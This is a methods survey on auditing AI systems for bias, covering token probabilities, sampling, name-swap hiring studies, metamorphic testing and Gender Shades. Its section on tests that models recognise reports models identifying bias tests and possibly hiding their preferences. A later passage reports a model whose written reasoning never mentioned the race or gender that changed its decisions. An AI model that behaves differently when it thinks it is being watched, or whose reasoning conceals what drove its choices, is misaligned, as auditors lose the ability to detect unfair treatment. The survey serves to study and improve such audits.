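In the sentence about thoroughness, the model Falcon-40B gave "nurse" a probability of 83.0 per cent and "physician" 1.7 per cent when the pronoun was "her". With "his", the probabilities were 38.6 and 37.1 per cent respectively. The model was right both times, so an accuracy-based measure would show no unfairness. But $D$ falls from 0.897 to almost zero, and $U$ is only 0.55. For comparison, if "Yes" were the right answer for both of the CVs above, the certainties would be 0.158 and 0.057, and $U$ would be 0.95.

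Weighting answers by confidence can also make a model look fairer. On sentences about nurses and physicians, Falcon-40B always identified the right person when the pronoun matched the stereotype, but only 37.5 per cent of the time when it didn't. This gap of 0.625 shrinks to 0.175 when Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues weight the answers by confidence, and they argue that accuracy exaggerates the bias. Their argument is persuasive if the software draws its answers at random from the model's probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token, it gives the same wrong answer every time, even when the right one was almost as likely, and the larger gap describes what users get.

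The researchers ran the test on ten open models with two datasets. WinoBias, from 2018, has 3,168 sentences built from templates. SynthBias has 31,756 sentences, which the researchers made by having GPT-4o write about pairs drawn from 40 occupations and asking human annotators to check the results. In 17,624 of the SynthBias sentences, the pronoun can refer to only one person, and in the rest it could refer to either. The table gives results for four models on the unambiguous sentences. Equalized odds is an accuracy-based measure that adds up the differences between groups in true and false positive rates, so lower values are fairer.

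| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds (rank) | UCerF (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 64.5% | 0.341 (5th) | 0.815 (1st) |
| Falcon-40B | 84.0% | 0.253 (2nd) | 0.793 (2nd) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 85.1% | 0.238 (1st) | 0.749 (3rd) |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9% | 0.309 (4th) | 0.678 (8th) |

The ranks are out of eight and leave out two Llama 3 models, whose published equalized odds values are identical to their accuracies and look like a printing error. Mistral-7B drops from fourth to last because it was often confident when its wrong answer matched a stereotype. That result seems solid, since Mistral-7B also came last when the researchers replaced perplexity with two other measures of uncertainty. Pythia-1B's first place is less secure, since it came first with one of those measures and sixth with the other.

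Pythia-1B also shows that a model can get a high fairness score by being uncertain about everyone. On a three-option multiple-choice version of WinoBias, it was right 34 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing, and its UCerF was 0.999. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues suggest multiplying fairness by accuracy to allow for this, which puts Falcon-40B first on SynthBias.

The formula has a more serious weakness when the pronoun could refer to either person. Because there is no right answer, it sets $D$ to $c$ whichever occupation the model chooses. A model that was 95 per cent sure that "she" meant the nurse and 95 per cent sure that "he" meant the physician would therefore get a perfect score of 1, despite following the stereotype both times. This means the score can't establish the paper's conclusion that Mistral-7B, which ranked first on the ambiguous WinoBias sentences, behaved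 equally whatever the pronoun. An auditor could avoid the problem by comparing the log-odds of the two occupations under each pronoun, because these depend on which occupation the model prefers.

### Two tests of the same stereotypes

If token probabilities measure something general about a model's bias, another test of the same stereotypes should rank models in roughly the same way. Felkner and colleagues checked this with WinoQueer, a collection of 46,036 sentence pairs based on a survey in which LGBTQ+ people described harmful things said about them. They rewrote it as a test of *textual entailment*, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the model judges whether "Sarah lacks moral fiber" follows from "Sarah is pansexual" and then whether it follows from "Sarah is straight", and the right answer is always "neither".

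They compared the two tests on six models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, each in its original form and in two versions trained further to reduce bias. They tried eight ways of turning the entailment results into a bias score, and the highest $R^2$ with the token-probability score was 0.328, which means that one score accounted for about a third of the variation in the other.

The disagreement was sometimes large enough to change the verdict on a model. Training RoBERTa-base on social media posts by LGBTQ+ people lowered its token-probability score from 69 to 54, close to the ideal of 50, but raised its entailment score from 73 to 78.

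This is good evidence that a model with a low token-probability score can still be biased, but weaker evidence that token probabilities are the worse measure. Only five of the 28 pairs of entailment scores had an $R^2$ above 0.5, so the entailment test is hardly a reliable standard. The researchers also had to train every model on about 400,000 entailment examples before that test, and this training may have changed the biases. The largest model in the wider study, GPT-2 XL, had only 1.6 billion parameters. Felkner and colleagues say neither measure is better in all cases and recommend using both, along with tests of the task the model will perform.

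### Whether the first token predicts the answer

Both of those tests use only token probabilities, not the model's written replies. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two. They gave six chat models 414 multiple-choice questions about public issues, taken from Pew Research Center surveys, and put the options in ten different orders. For each question, they recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token and which option the model chose in its written reply.

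The option given the highest probability at the first position differed from the model's written answer 66.2 per cent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and 13.3 per cent of the time for the largest, with 70 billion. On exam questions with right answers, the mismatch rate ranged from 51.4 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 down to 9.0 per cent for Mixtral-8x7B. Many chat models open with a word such as "Sure" before they answer, so the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" at the first position may have little to do with the choice that follows.

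Refusals were another cause. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4 per cent of the opinion questions. Log-odds don't show this. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.07, "No" has 0.03, and the other 0.90 goes to "I" as the start of "I can't help with that", the log-odds are 0.85, the same as for 0.70 and 0.30. A model that refused to assess applicants with certain names would be treating them differently, and an auditor who looked only at the log-odds would miss it. The auditor can check for refusals by adding the probabilities of the two answers. If the sum is 0.10 instead of nearly 1, the auditor should read the replies.

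These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the larger ones followed the answer format much better, so mismatches are probably rarer in current models, though they may not have disappeared. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked language models to choose the better of two pieces of code, A or B. One small model trained for code gave a usable verdict on about 99 per cent of inputs, while a general model from the same family did so on only about 44 per cent. Even a mismatch of 10 per cent matters to a fairness audit if it occurs mainly for one group, because the gap the audit has to measure may be no larger.

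Critics of token probabilities have long made a broader version of this argument. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) cites earlier work in which probability-based measures didn't correlate with discriminatory decisions. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) ranks measures based on generated text as the most reliable, but says probabilities still offer useful insight.

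Using written answers has its own problems, because auditors must convert free text into data. Wang, Ma and colleagues identified the chosen option correctly only 55 per cent of the time by matching strings, compared with 99 per cent using a classifier they trained on about 1,000 labelled replies. Measures of tone or toxicity usually depend on a second model, which may also be biased. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* notes that such text-based measures have correlated poorly with one another.

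Probabilities can also reveal things that a model's answers don't. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) tested whether models can distinguish plausible events from implausible ones. Comparing sentence probabilities worked consistently across models, while most prompting methods did no better than chance for most models. This supports using probabilities to study what a model has learned, but probabilities alone don't show how the model affects an applicant, because the employer acts on its reply.

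Token probabilities and written replies partly measure different things, and an auditor can use both. With probabilities, the auditor can efficiently search thousands of CV pairs for the names and jobs where the model's preferences differ most. The auditor can then collect written replies for those pairs, and for a random sample of the others, to check whether the difference appears in the text users see. A report that a model discriminates against applicants should be based on the written replies.

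### Wording, option order and tuning

Small changes to a prompt can move token probabilities as much as changing a name does. In one SynthBias pair, replacing a baker's "amazing pastries" with "delicious pastries" lowered the fairness score from 0.918 to 0.792. That drop is almost as large as the difference between the fairest and least fair models on the whole dataset. Such effects largely average out across thousands of sentences, but an auditor who uses a single template can't rely on this. Felkner and colleagues found that the choice of "straight", "cisgender" or "heterosexual" in the comparison sentence affected token-probability scores more than most other factors, although it should hardly matter.

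Changing the form of the question can change how models rank for fairness. On WinoBias, Falcon-40B ranked second of eight when it completed a sentence and seventh when it chose from a list. Examples in the prompt can matter as much. When Wang, Ma and colleagues showed the largest Llama 2 a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the prompt told the model to begin with a single letter.

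A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), measured how much models' answers varied when the researchers introduced typos, swapped words or shuffled the options. Shuffling the options had the largest effect. On a scale where 0 means the answers never changed, Google's Gemma-7B scored 0.87 after shuffling when its answers were read from the first token, and 0.56 when they were read from the written text. Mistral-7B, whose first token usually matched its written answer, scored 0.52 on both. Because Gemma often began its replies with "Answer:", the researchers also tried reading the probabilities at the third token, which helped slightly but still did worse than reading the text.

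More recent models are still sensitive to how a question is presented. In Zhao and colleagues' code-judging experiments, adding distracting material to the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on one task from 77 to 63 per cent.

A pair test removes some of this noise because both CVs appear in the same prompt. If listing "Yes" first adds 0.5 to the log-odds for both applicants, the difference between them doesn't change. The difference does change if the effect is stronger for one name, as it was for one pronoun in the pastry example. The auditor can check for this by repeating the test with the options reversed and with several wordings, and can then report how much the gap varies.

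Another difficulty is that tuning a model to follow instructions can push its token probabilities towards 0 and 1. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compared untuned and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics problems. The untuned version spread its probability over several first tokens, while the tuned one put nearly all of it on one. When the researchers forced the tuned model to start with one of its less likely tokens, it still solved the problems about as often. For questions like these, the probability of the first token reflected how the model tends to open its reply and was a poor indicator of whether the answer would be right.

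Extreme probabilities also make log-odds harder to interpret. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9999 for one name and 0.9998 for another, the log-odds differ by 0.69, almost twice the gap in the two-CV example. But the second applicant would get only one more "No" in every 10,000 replies. An auditor should therefore report the probabilities next to the log-odds.

### Which models still return probabilities

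Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can read the probability of every token. For a commercial model, the auditor sees only what the provider chooses to return. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a developer can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though the API sometimes returns fewer and not every model supports the option.

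Models don't return token probabilities in reasoning modes, in which they work through a problem before answering. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove the log-probability settings unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow "none", so they return no probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow it, which implies that they return probabilities when reasoning is off. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", so they presumably don't return probabilities either.

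Token probabilities are inexpensive to collect where they are available. OpenAI's *Models* lists GPT-6 Luna at \$0.10 per million input tokens, so 10,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each would cost about \$1. The limit of 20 tokens is rarely a problem for yes-or-no questions. If "No" isn't among the 20, its probability is at most that of the last token listed, so the auditor can still calculate a minimum for the log-odds of "Yes" over "No".

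The larger problem is that an employer may use a model with reasoning on, while the auditor can get probabilities only with reasoning off. Results from one setting may not carry over to the other. When Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues had models write out their reasoning on WinoBias, Mistral-7B rose from last to first of eight in fairness, and Falcon-40B fell from second to seventh.

Nor would it help much if providers returned the probability of the final answer after reasoning. The probability that an applicant gets a "Yes" is

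$$P(\text{Yes})=\sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid r)$$

where $r$ runs over every line of reasoning the model might write. Once it has written one, it has usually made up its mind. Mistral-7B's average perplexity fell from 1.200 to 1.006 with reasoning, where 1 means complete certainty. A model could argue its way to "Yes" in 70 per cent of runs for one name and 62 per cent for the other, and report a probability close to 1 for its answer every time. To see that difference, the auditor has to put the same CV to the model many times and count the answers.

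## Auditing language models that return only text

If a language model returns no token probabilities, an auditor can estimate how likely each answer is by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Detecting a modest gap between two applicants this way takes hundreds of replies. The auditor can instead ask the model for a rating or compare the full text of its replies, but then has to work out what a difference in numbers or wording means for the applicant.

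### Counting repeated answers

For the two CVs that get a "Yes" 70 and 62 per cent of the time, an auditor needs about 546 replies to each version, or 1,092 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 per cent significance level. With only 100 replies to each, the chance falls to about 22 per cent. Smaller gaps require far more replies, such as 9,800 per version for a gap of 2 percentage points between rates near one half.

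*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) tested how well repeated samples can replace exact token probabilities. With 1,000 samples, the results nearly matched those from exact probabilities in most settings. The task was to identify which model wrote a text, so this doesn't show that 1,000 replies are enough for a fairness audit. If a model answers "Yes" 70% of the time, 1,000 replies give a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

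An auditor who wants the average gap across applicants should spread the replies over many CVs. With $k$ CVs and $m$ replies to each version, the variance of the estimated average gap is

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{k}+\frac{v}{km}$$

Here $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the true gap from one CV to the next, and $v$ is the average of $p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)$. If the total $km$ is fixed, increasing the number of CVs shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose $\sigma_d$ is 10 points, $v$ is the same as in the two-CV example, and the auditor can collect 546 replies per group. Using them all on one CV gives a margin of error of about 20 points for the average gap, while using 546 CVs with one reply per version gives a margin of less than 6 points. Collecting hundreds of replies to a single CV makes sense only if the auditor wants to prove something about that CV.

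### When the provider fixes the randomness

A setting called *temperature* controls how random the replies are. The software divides every $z_t$, the number the model computes for token $t$, by the temperature $T$ before turning it into a probability:

$$P_T(t)=\frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

The log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are therefore also divided by $T$. The table shows what happens to the two CVs if the model answers immediately and only with "Yes" or "No".

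| Temperature | "Yes" to first CV | "Yes" to second CV | Gap in points | Replies needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 56.1% | 4.3 | about 2,010 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 62.0% | 8.0 | 546 |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 72.7% | 11.8 | 186 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | no gap to detect |

The same model can show a gap of 12 points or none, depending on the temperature. An auditor who can choose the temperature should use the same one as the employer. If the provider fixes the temperature for all customers, the auditor and the employer at least have the same setting.

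At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so 546 replies to one CV contain no more information than one reply. The auditor has to vary the CVs instead. Changing the name alters the reply only for CVs close to the point where the model switches from "No" to "Yes", as with loan applicants near a decision boundary.

A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that two of the services they used added randomness they couldn't control. An auditor should therefore submit some CVs twice, unchanged, to see how often the decision changes by itself.

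### Name-swap experiments in hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large experiment of this kind at temperature 0. They took 6,006 American job postings and made four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. They told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to each applicant separately. The table shows four of the models, and a positive gap means that the model favoured White names.

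| Model | Only the White-named applicant gets "yes" | Only the Black-named applicant gets "yes" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

If names make no difference on average, the two kinds of disagreement should be about equally common. McNemar's test checks this. With $b$ and $c$ as the two counts, it computes

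$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. GPT-3.5-turbo scores 186 and GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.6. Yet GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396. Gao and colleagues treated the answers as deterministic, so their experiment can't show how many of these disagreements would have occurred without a change of name. For a language model, one pair with different decisions is much weaker evidence of discrimination than it is for a fixed loan model.

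None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names at the 5 per cent level before any correction for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods reversed the bias, but they included only one model from 2023 and didn't test the effect of training.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit in which An and colleagues had leading models score more than 360,000 randomised CVs. They found that the models gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women. An audit that compared only the average scores of Black and White applicants could miss these differences, because they partly cancel.

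*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) tested gender bias by making models choose between an equally qualified man and woman, using 332,044 Indian job advertisements. Ministral chose the woman 1.4 per cent of the time and Gemma 87.3 per cent. These gaps are far larger than those in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the largest was 5.8 points in favour of women. The forced choice probably explains part of the difference. A model that slightly favours men can still answer "yes" for both applicants when it assesses them separately, but when it must choose one, the same slight preference can lead it to reject the woman nearly every time.

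Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models and found no reliable gap. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. But they used only 12 basic applications in each field, and at temperature 0, a small effect of names on decisions shows up only if some of those 12 are borderline. Their result is good evidence against large gaps on these applications, but it doesn't rule out gaps of 1 or 2 points across thousands of different jobs.

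### Asking for a rating

A rating can reveal a difference between two applicants who receive the same decision. If a model says "Yes" to both but rates one 74 and the other 70, the auditor can see the difference from two replies. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six ways of asking four models to assess 210 CVs. It found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did, and it found little or no bias linked to names.

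This supports using ratings to compare candidates, but it doesn't show that a model that rates a CV 70 would answer "Yes" to it 70 per cent of the time. Stated confidence can be misleading even on factual questions, where GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident. There is less evidence on how well ratings predict repeated hiring decisions, or whether they predict them equally well for different groups.

Vohra and Ravikiran come closest to a comparison by group, because they collected both ratings and decisions on the same applications. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was not significant after their correction. The gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. The results were therefore consistent across the two formats, but there was too little bias in either to test whether ratings would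 reveal a large gap in decisions.

An auditor can check whether equal ratings lead to equal decisions by collecting ratings for many CVs and then asking for decisions on them in separate conversations. If men rated 70 get a "Yes" 70 per cent of the time and women rated 70 get one 62 per cent of the time, there is an 8-point gap in decisions despite the equal ratings. Detecting it takes about 546 men and 546 women with that rating, which offsets much of the reduction in queries from using ratings.

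*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless ones and found that a Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower when the CV had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. A lower rating for having a name isn't evidence of a gap between men and women, so an auditor looking for one needs to compare men's names with women's.

### Metamorphic testing

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. The rule linking the change to its expected effect is called a *metamorphic relation*. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, replacing "male nurse" with "female nurse" in a request for career advice shouldn't make the advice worse, even though nobody can say what the ideal advice is.

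Random variation in replies makes it harder to check whether changing the name on a CV affects the model's answer. If a model returns "Yes" for a CV 70 per cent of the time, two replies to that same CV differ with probability $2\times0.70\times0.30=0.42$. If changing the name lowers the rate to 62 per cent, replies to the two versions differ with probability $0.70\times0.38+0.30\times0.62=0.452$. A test that compares single replies would therefore report almost as many violations when the name stays the same as when it changes.

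Salimian and colleagues built six relations for questions that invite a stereotype, such as whether men or women are lazier. They took 385 questions from the BiasAsker collection, rewrote each in six ways and asked six models each version three times. GPT-4o-mini labelled a reply biased if it chose a group or accepted the stereotype, and the majority of the three labels decided each case. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human reviewers on 96.7 per cent of a sample of 420.

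| Change to the question | Models with significantly more biased answers (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Call it hypothetical | 0 |
| Present it as academic curiosity | 1 |
| Say that both groups are in identical circumstances | 3 |
| Add a related sentence | 4 |
| Reverse the attribute, as in "less" for "more" | 5 |
| Swap the order of the groups | 0 |

Adding a related sentence had the largest effect on Llama 3.1-8B, which avoided a biased answer on 61.3 per cent of the original questions but only 33.8 per cent of the rewritten ones. The academic framing made GPT-4o-mini significantly less biased. Averaged over all six relations, the share of questions without a biased answer fell by 1.7 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

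These results show that a model which refuses a loaded question may answer it in another form. They provide little evidence about unequal treatment, because most of the changes reframe the question and none gives two people the same task. The totals can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-3.5-turbo declined to say whether tall or skinny people were more dishonest, but chose tall people when the order of the two groups was reversed. This difference could be due to chance, even with a majority vote over three replies to each version. If a model gives a biased answer 40 per cent of the time, two such votes on the same question disagree 46 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for two single replies.

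*GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) generates prompts that combine several traits, such as ethnicity, occupation and income. It starts with 15 templates, replaces some traits and pushes others to extremes, for example from no children to many. This produced 37,000 prompts, of which the study used 7,000. Eight relations then remove, replace, negate or reorder traits. A classifier labels the tone of each reply with an emotion such as happy or sad, and the test counts a fault when tones that should match under a relation do not.

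GenFair found faults in 73 per cent of pairs for GPT-4 and 69 per cent for Llama 3. Plain templates found them in 54 and 51 per cent, and ASTRAEA, an older method that builds sentences from grammar rules, found them in 39 and 36 per cent.

A high fault rate here doesn't mean the models treated people unfairly in most cases. One relation changes a nurse who is recognised for good care into one who is not, which ought to change the tone of the reply. In a worked example, the applicant changes from a woman to a man and also from a beginner to a senior engineer. Srinivasan and Abdel used one reply per prompt and give the temperature as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. If a model's replies to a prompt were happy 50 per cent of the time, sad 30 per cent and surprised 20 per cent, two replies to that same prompt would differ in tone 62 per cent of the time.

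### Comparing sets of replies word by word

Distribution-based sensitivity analysis, or DBSA, deals with random replies by comparing many at once. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, designed it to show which words in a prompt affect the answer. It needs only text output and works as follows:

1. It collects 40 replies to the original prompt.
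2. It replaces one word with a close synonym, which another language model suggests, and collects 40 replies to the new prompt.
3. It turns each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Replies with similar meanings get similar lists, so rewording alone should count for little.
4. It calculates the *energy distance* between the two sets:

$$E=2A-B-C$$

Here $A$ is the average distance between a reply to the original prompt and a reply to the new one, $B$ is the average distance among the original replies, and $C$ is the average distance among the new ones.
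5. It mixes all 80 replies, splits them at random into two sets of 40 and recalculates $E$. It does this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of splits whose $E$ is at least as large as the original.
6. It repeats this for other synonyms and other words, averages the results for each word, and highlights the words with the largest effects.

Subtracting $B$ and $C$ removes the ordinary variation between replies. Suppose the replies are only "Yes" or "No", with a distance of 0 between equal answers and 1 between different ones. For "Yes" rates of $p$ and $q$, the formula simplifies to $E=2(p-q)^2$. With rates of 0.70 and 0.62, $A$ is 0.452, $B$ is 0.420 and $C$ is 0.471, so $E$ is about 0.013. If the rates were equal, $E$ would be zero, apart from sampling error, however random the answers were.

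A fairness auditor can replace a name or group instead of looking for synonyms, and use swaps within the same group as a baseline.

Forty replies are too few to detect modest effects. If a model answers "Yes" at a rate of 0.70 to one version of a prompt and 0.62 to another, a test with 40 replies per version has roughly a 12 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In a medical example, Rauba and colleagues found no significant effect for any of the five highest-ranked words and took this as confirmation that the model was stable, but with so few replies the result is weak evidence. Averaging p-values over synonyms can also hide an effect. Values of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.33, although the first synonym clearly changed the replies.

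An auditor cannot apply the findings to another model. The rankings of important words correlated at only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The method also requires many replies for long prompts. With three synonyms for each of 50 words, it takes 6,040 replies, even if the auditor reuses the 40 replies to the original prompt.

### Judging whether free text differs unfairly

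An energy distance shows that two sets of replies differ, but not which applicant is better off. Longer advice, a warmer tone or a new warning could each produce the same distance. The auditor needs a measure linked to some benefit or harm, and has to compare the gap between applicants on that measure with the variation that appears when the same prompt is repeated.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) audited nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. Each CV appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. The first three sentences of a summary described the applicant's experience, and the fourth assessed how well that experience fitted the job. The researchers also ran every prompt twice with the same name to get a baseline for random variation.

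Average sentiment differed between groups by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The differences were concentrated in a few extreme cases, mostly in the fourth sentence. In one case, the model wrote that an applicant for chief executive had the "ability to direct staff" when given one name, but listed staff management as experience when given another.

To see whether such differences mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had two language models score the applicants out of 10. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the fourth sentence of summaries written by Gemma, changing an applicant's name moved their score across a pass mark of 6 in 8.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 5.6 per cent when it saw the full CV. When Gemma did the scoring, the figures were 10.2 and 2.9 per cent. The changes under GPT-4o-mini didn't consistently favour any group, so an audit of average scores would have missed them.

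The baseline is important for interpreting the extreme cases, because between 72 and 88 per cent of the summaries that changed unusually when the name changed were also unstable when the name stayed the same. An auditor who published the most striking pairs as proof of discrimination would mostly be showing CVs that the model describes inconsistently anyway. This inconsistency may still be unfair to the applicant, but it is a different problem from favouring a group.

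### Tests that models recognise

A model could behave better because it recognises a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier requests and asked what each one was for. When a request had presented four identical applications side by side under names from different racial groups, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time without being offered that answer, and every time when it was a listed option.

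The models also ranked all four applicants equally in every such case. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal rankings could mean that a model is hiding its preferences, but they are also the sensible response to nearly identical applications, so the side-by-side test can't show whether recognition changed the result.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality. Without prompting, the models then identified only 2 per cent of the requests as bias tests. When given the multiple-choice question, they identified 70 per cent, but they also chose that answer for 74 per cent of similar requests with no contrast between groups, so listing the option probably suggested the answer. When applications were submitted one at a time, the models identified 0 per cent as bias tests without prompting,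 so this is a simple way to make a test less obvious.

It is unclear how much disguise changes the measured bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable racial gap in their disguised rankings. They cite Lukk's study of charitable aid, in which disparities grew several times larger under disguise. But when they recalculated the ranking penalty for Asian applicants, they found that it grew only from 0.050 to 0.075 positions.

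Mixing applications creates other risks. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any racial or gender gap in the rankings, so the auditor has to rotate the order. In a separate check on wording, a scheduling error paired Black names with weaker applications, which made their ratings appear 0.32 points lower. The difference fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

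### Adding realistic context

A model may pass a short, artificial test and still treat groups differently when given an employer's full instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models simple hiring tasks with an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then kept the instruction but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black applicants for interviews at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than White applicants. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

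Across the models and companies, the largest gaps in interview rates were about 12 points, and they consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Meta's description contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but removing them left gaps of similar size. (The researchers could reduce the gaps by changing the activations of open models, which requires white-box access.)

In the Meta test, the measurable racial gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering. The gap returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. They had to use an older Claude model for this second test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An auditor who tested the models only with reasoning and without the quota would have cleared all three.

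Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, so the difference could be detected only by comparing its decisions.

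## Audits of systems in use

An auditor can study how a system treats people in practice by sending it queries or examining records of its past decisions. Queries let the auditor control the inputs, as in a pair test, but the results may not hold for the people the system is used on.

Records from a system in use cover the people it assessed, who may differ in more than race. If the records show that an employer's software accepted 30 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of White ones, that gap really occurred. But they can't show whether a rejected Black applicant would have been accepted if she had been White and otherwise the same.

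### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known early audit by query, tested three commercial services that label a photographed face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the usual test sets hid errors, because people with lighter skin made up 79.6 per cent of one standard collection and 86.2 per cent of another. If dark-skinned women make up 5 per cent of a test set, a service can misclassify a third of them and lose less than two percentage points of overall accuracy.

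Gender Shades built its own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the set, or about 270 people.

The error rate was as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and never above 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. With 270 darker-skinned women in the sample, the margin of error on the higher figure is about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

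The IBM, Microsoft and Face++ services all returned a label, which is enough to calculate error rates if the auditor already knows the right answers. Only IBM's service also returned a confidence score. Its scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. Without scores from the other two, the researchers couldn't compare AUC gaps across the three services or test whether a different threshold would have reduced the errors.

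The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. In August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, a follow-up audit tested the services on the same photographs. The table shows the difference between each service's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Service | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
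| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

The companies had not received the test set, so they probably didn't achieve these gains by tuning their software to it. The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.4 per cent and Kairos's was 22.5 per cent. This fits the idea that public criticism pushed the three named companies to improve. But with no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, the comparison can't show how much a service would have improved without being named.

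These error rates apply to official portraits, in which people face the camera in good light. They don't measure how many people the services misclassified in use, because that depends on the photographs that customers submitted. An auditor would need the customers' records to count the people affected.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

In American employment law, a hiring procedure has an *adverse impact* if it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another, even if the employer didn't intend this. The usual test comes from the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply it, the test has two conditions. The group's impact ratio must be below 0.8, which is the four-fifths rule, and the difference in selection rates must be statistically significant. To check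 significance, they calculate

$$z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_g}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{top}}}+\frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

where $s_g$ is the group's selection rate, $s_{\text{top}}$ is that of the most selected group, the $n$s are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate of the two groups together. The difference is significant if $z$ is at least 1.96.

Adverse impact can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. *Written EEOC Testimony on AI in Employment Decisions* (Scherer, 2023) explains that an employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", so the defence concerns a particular job. This area of law may change, because a 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of liability for unintended disparities.

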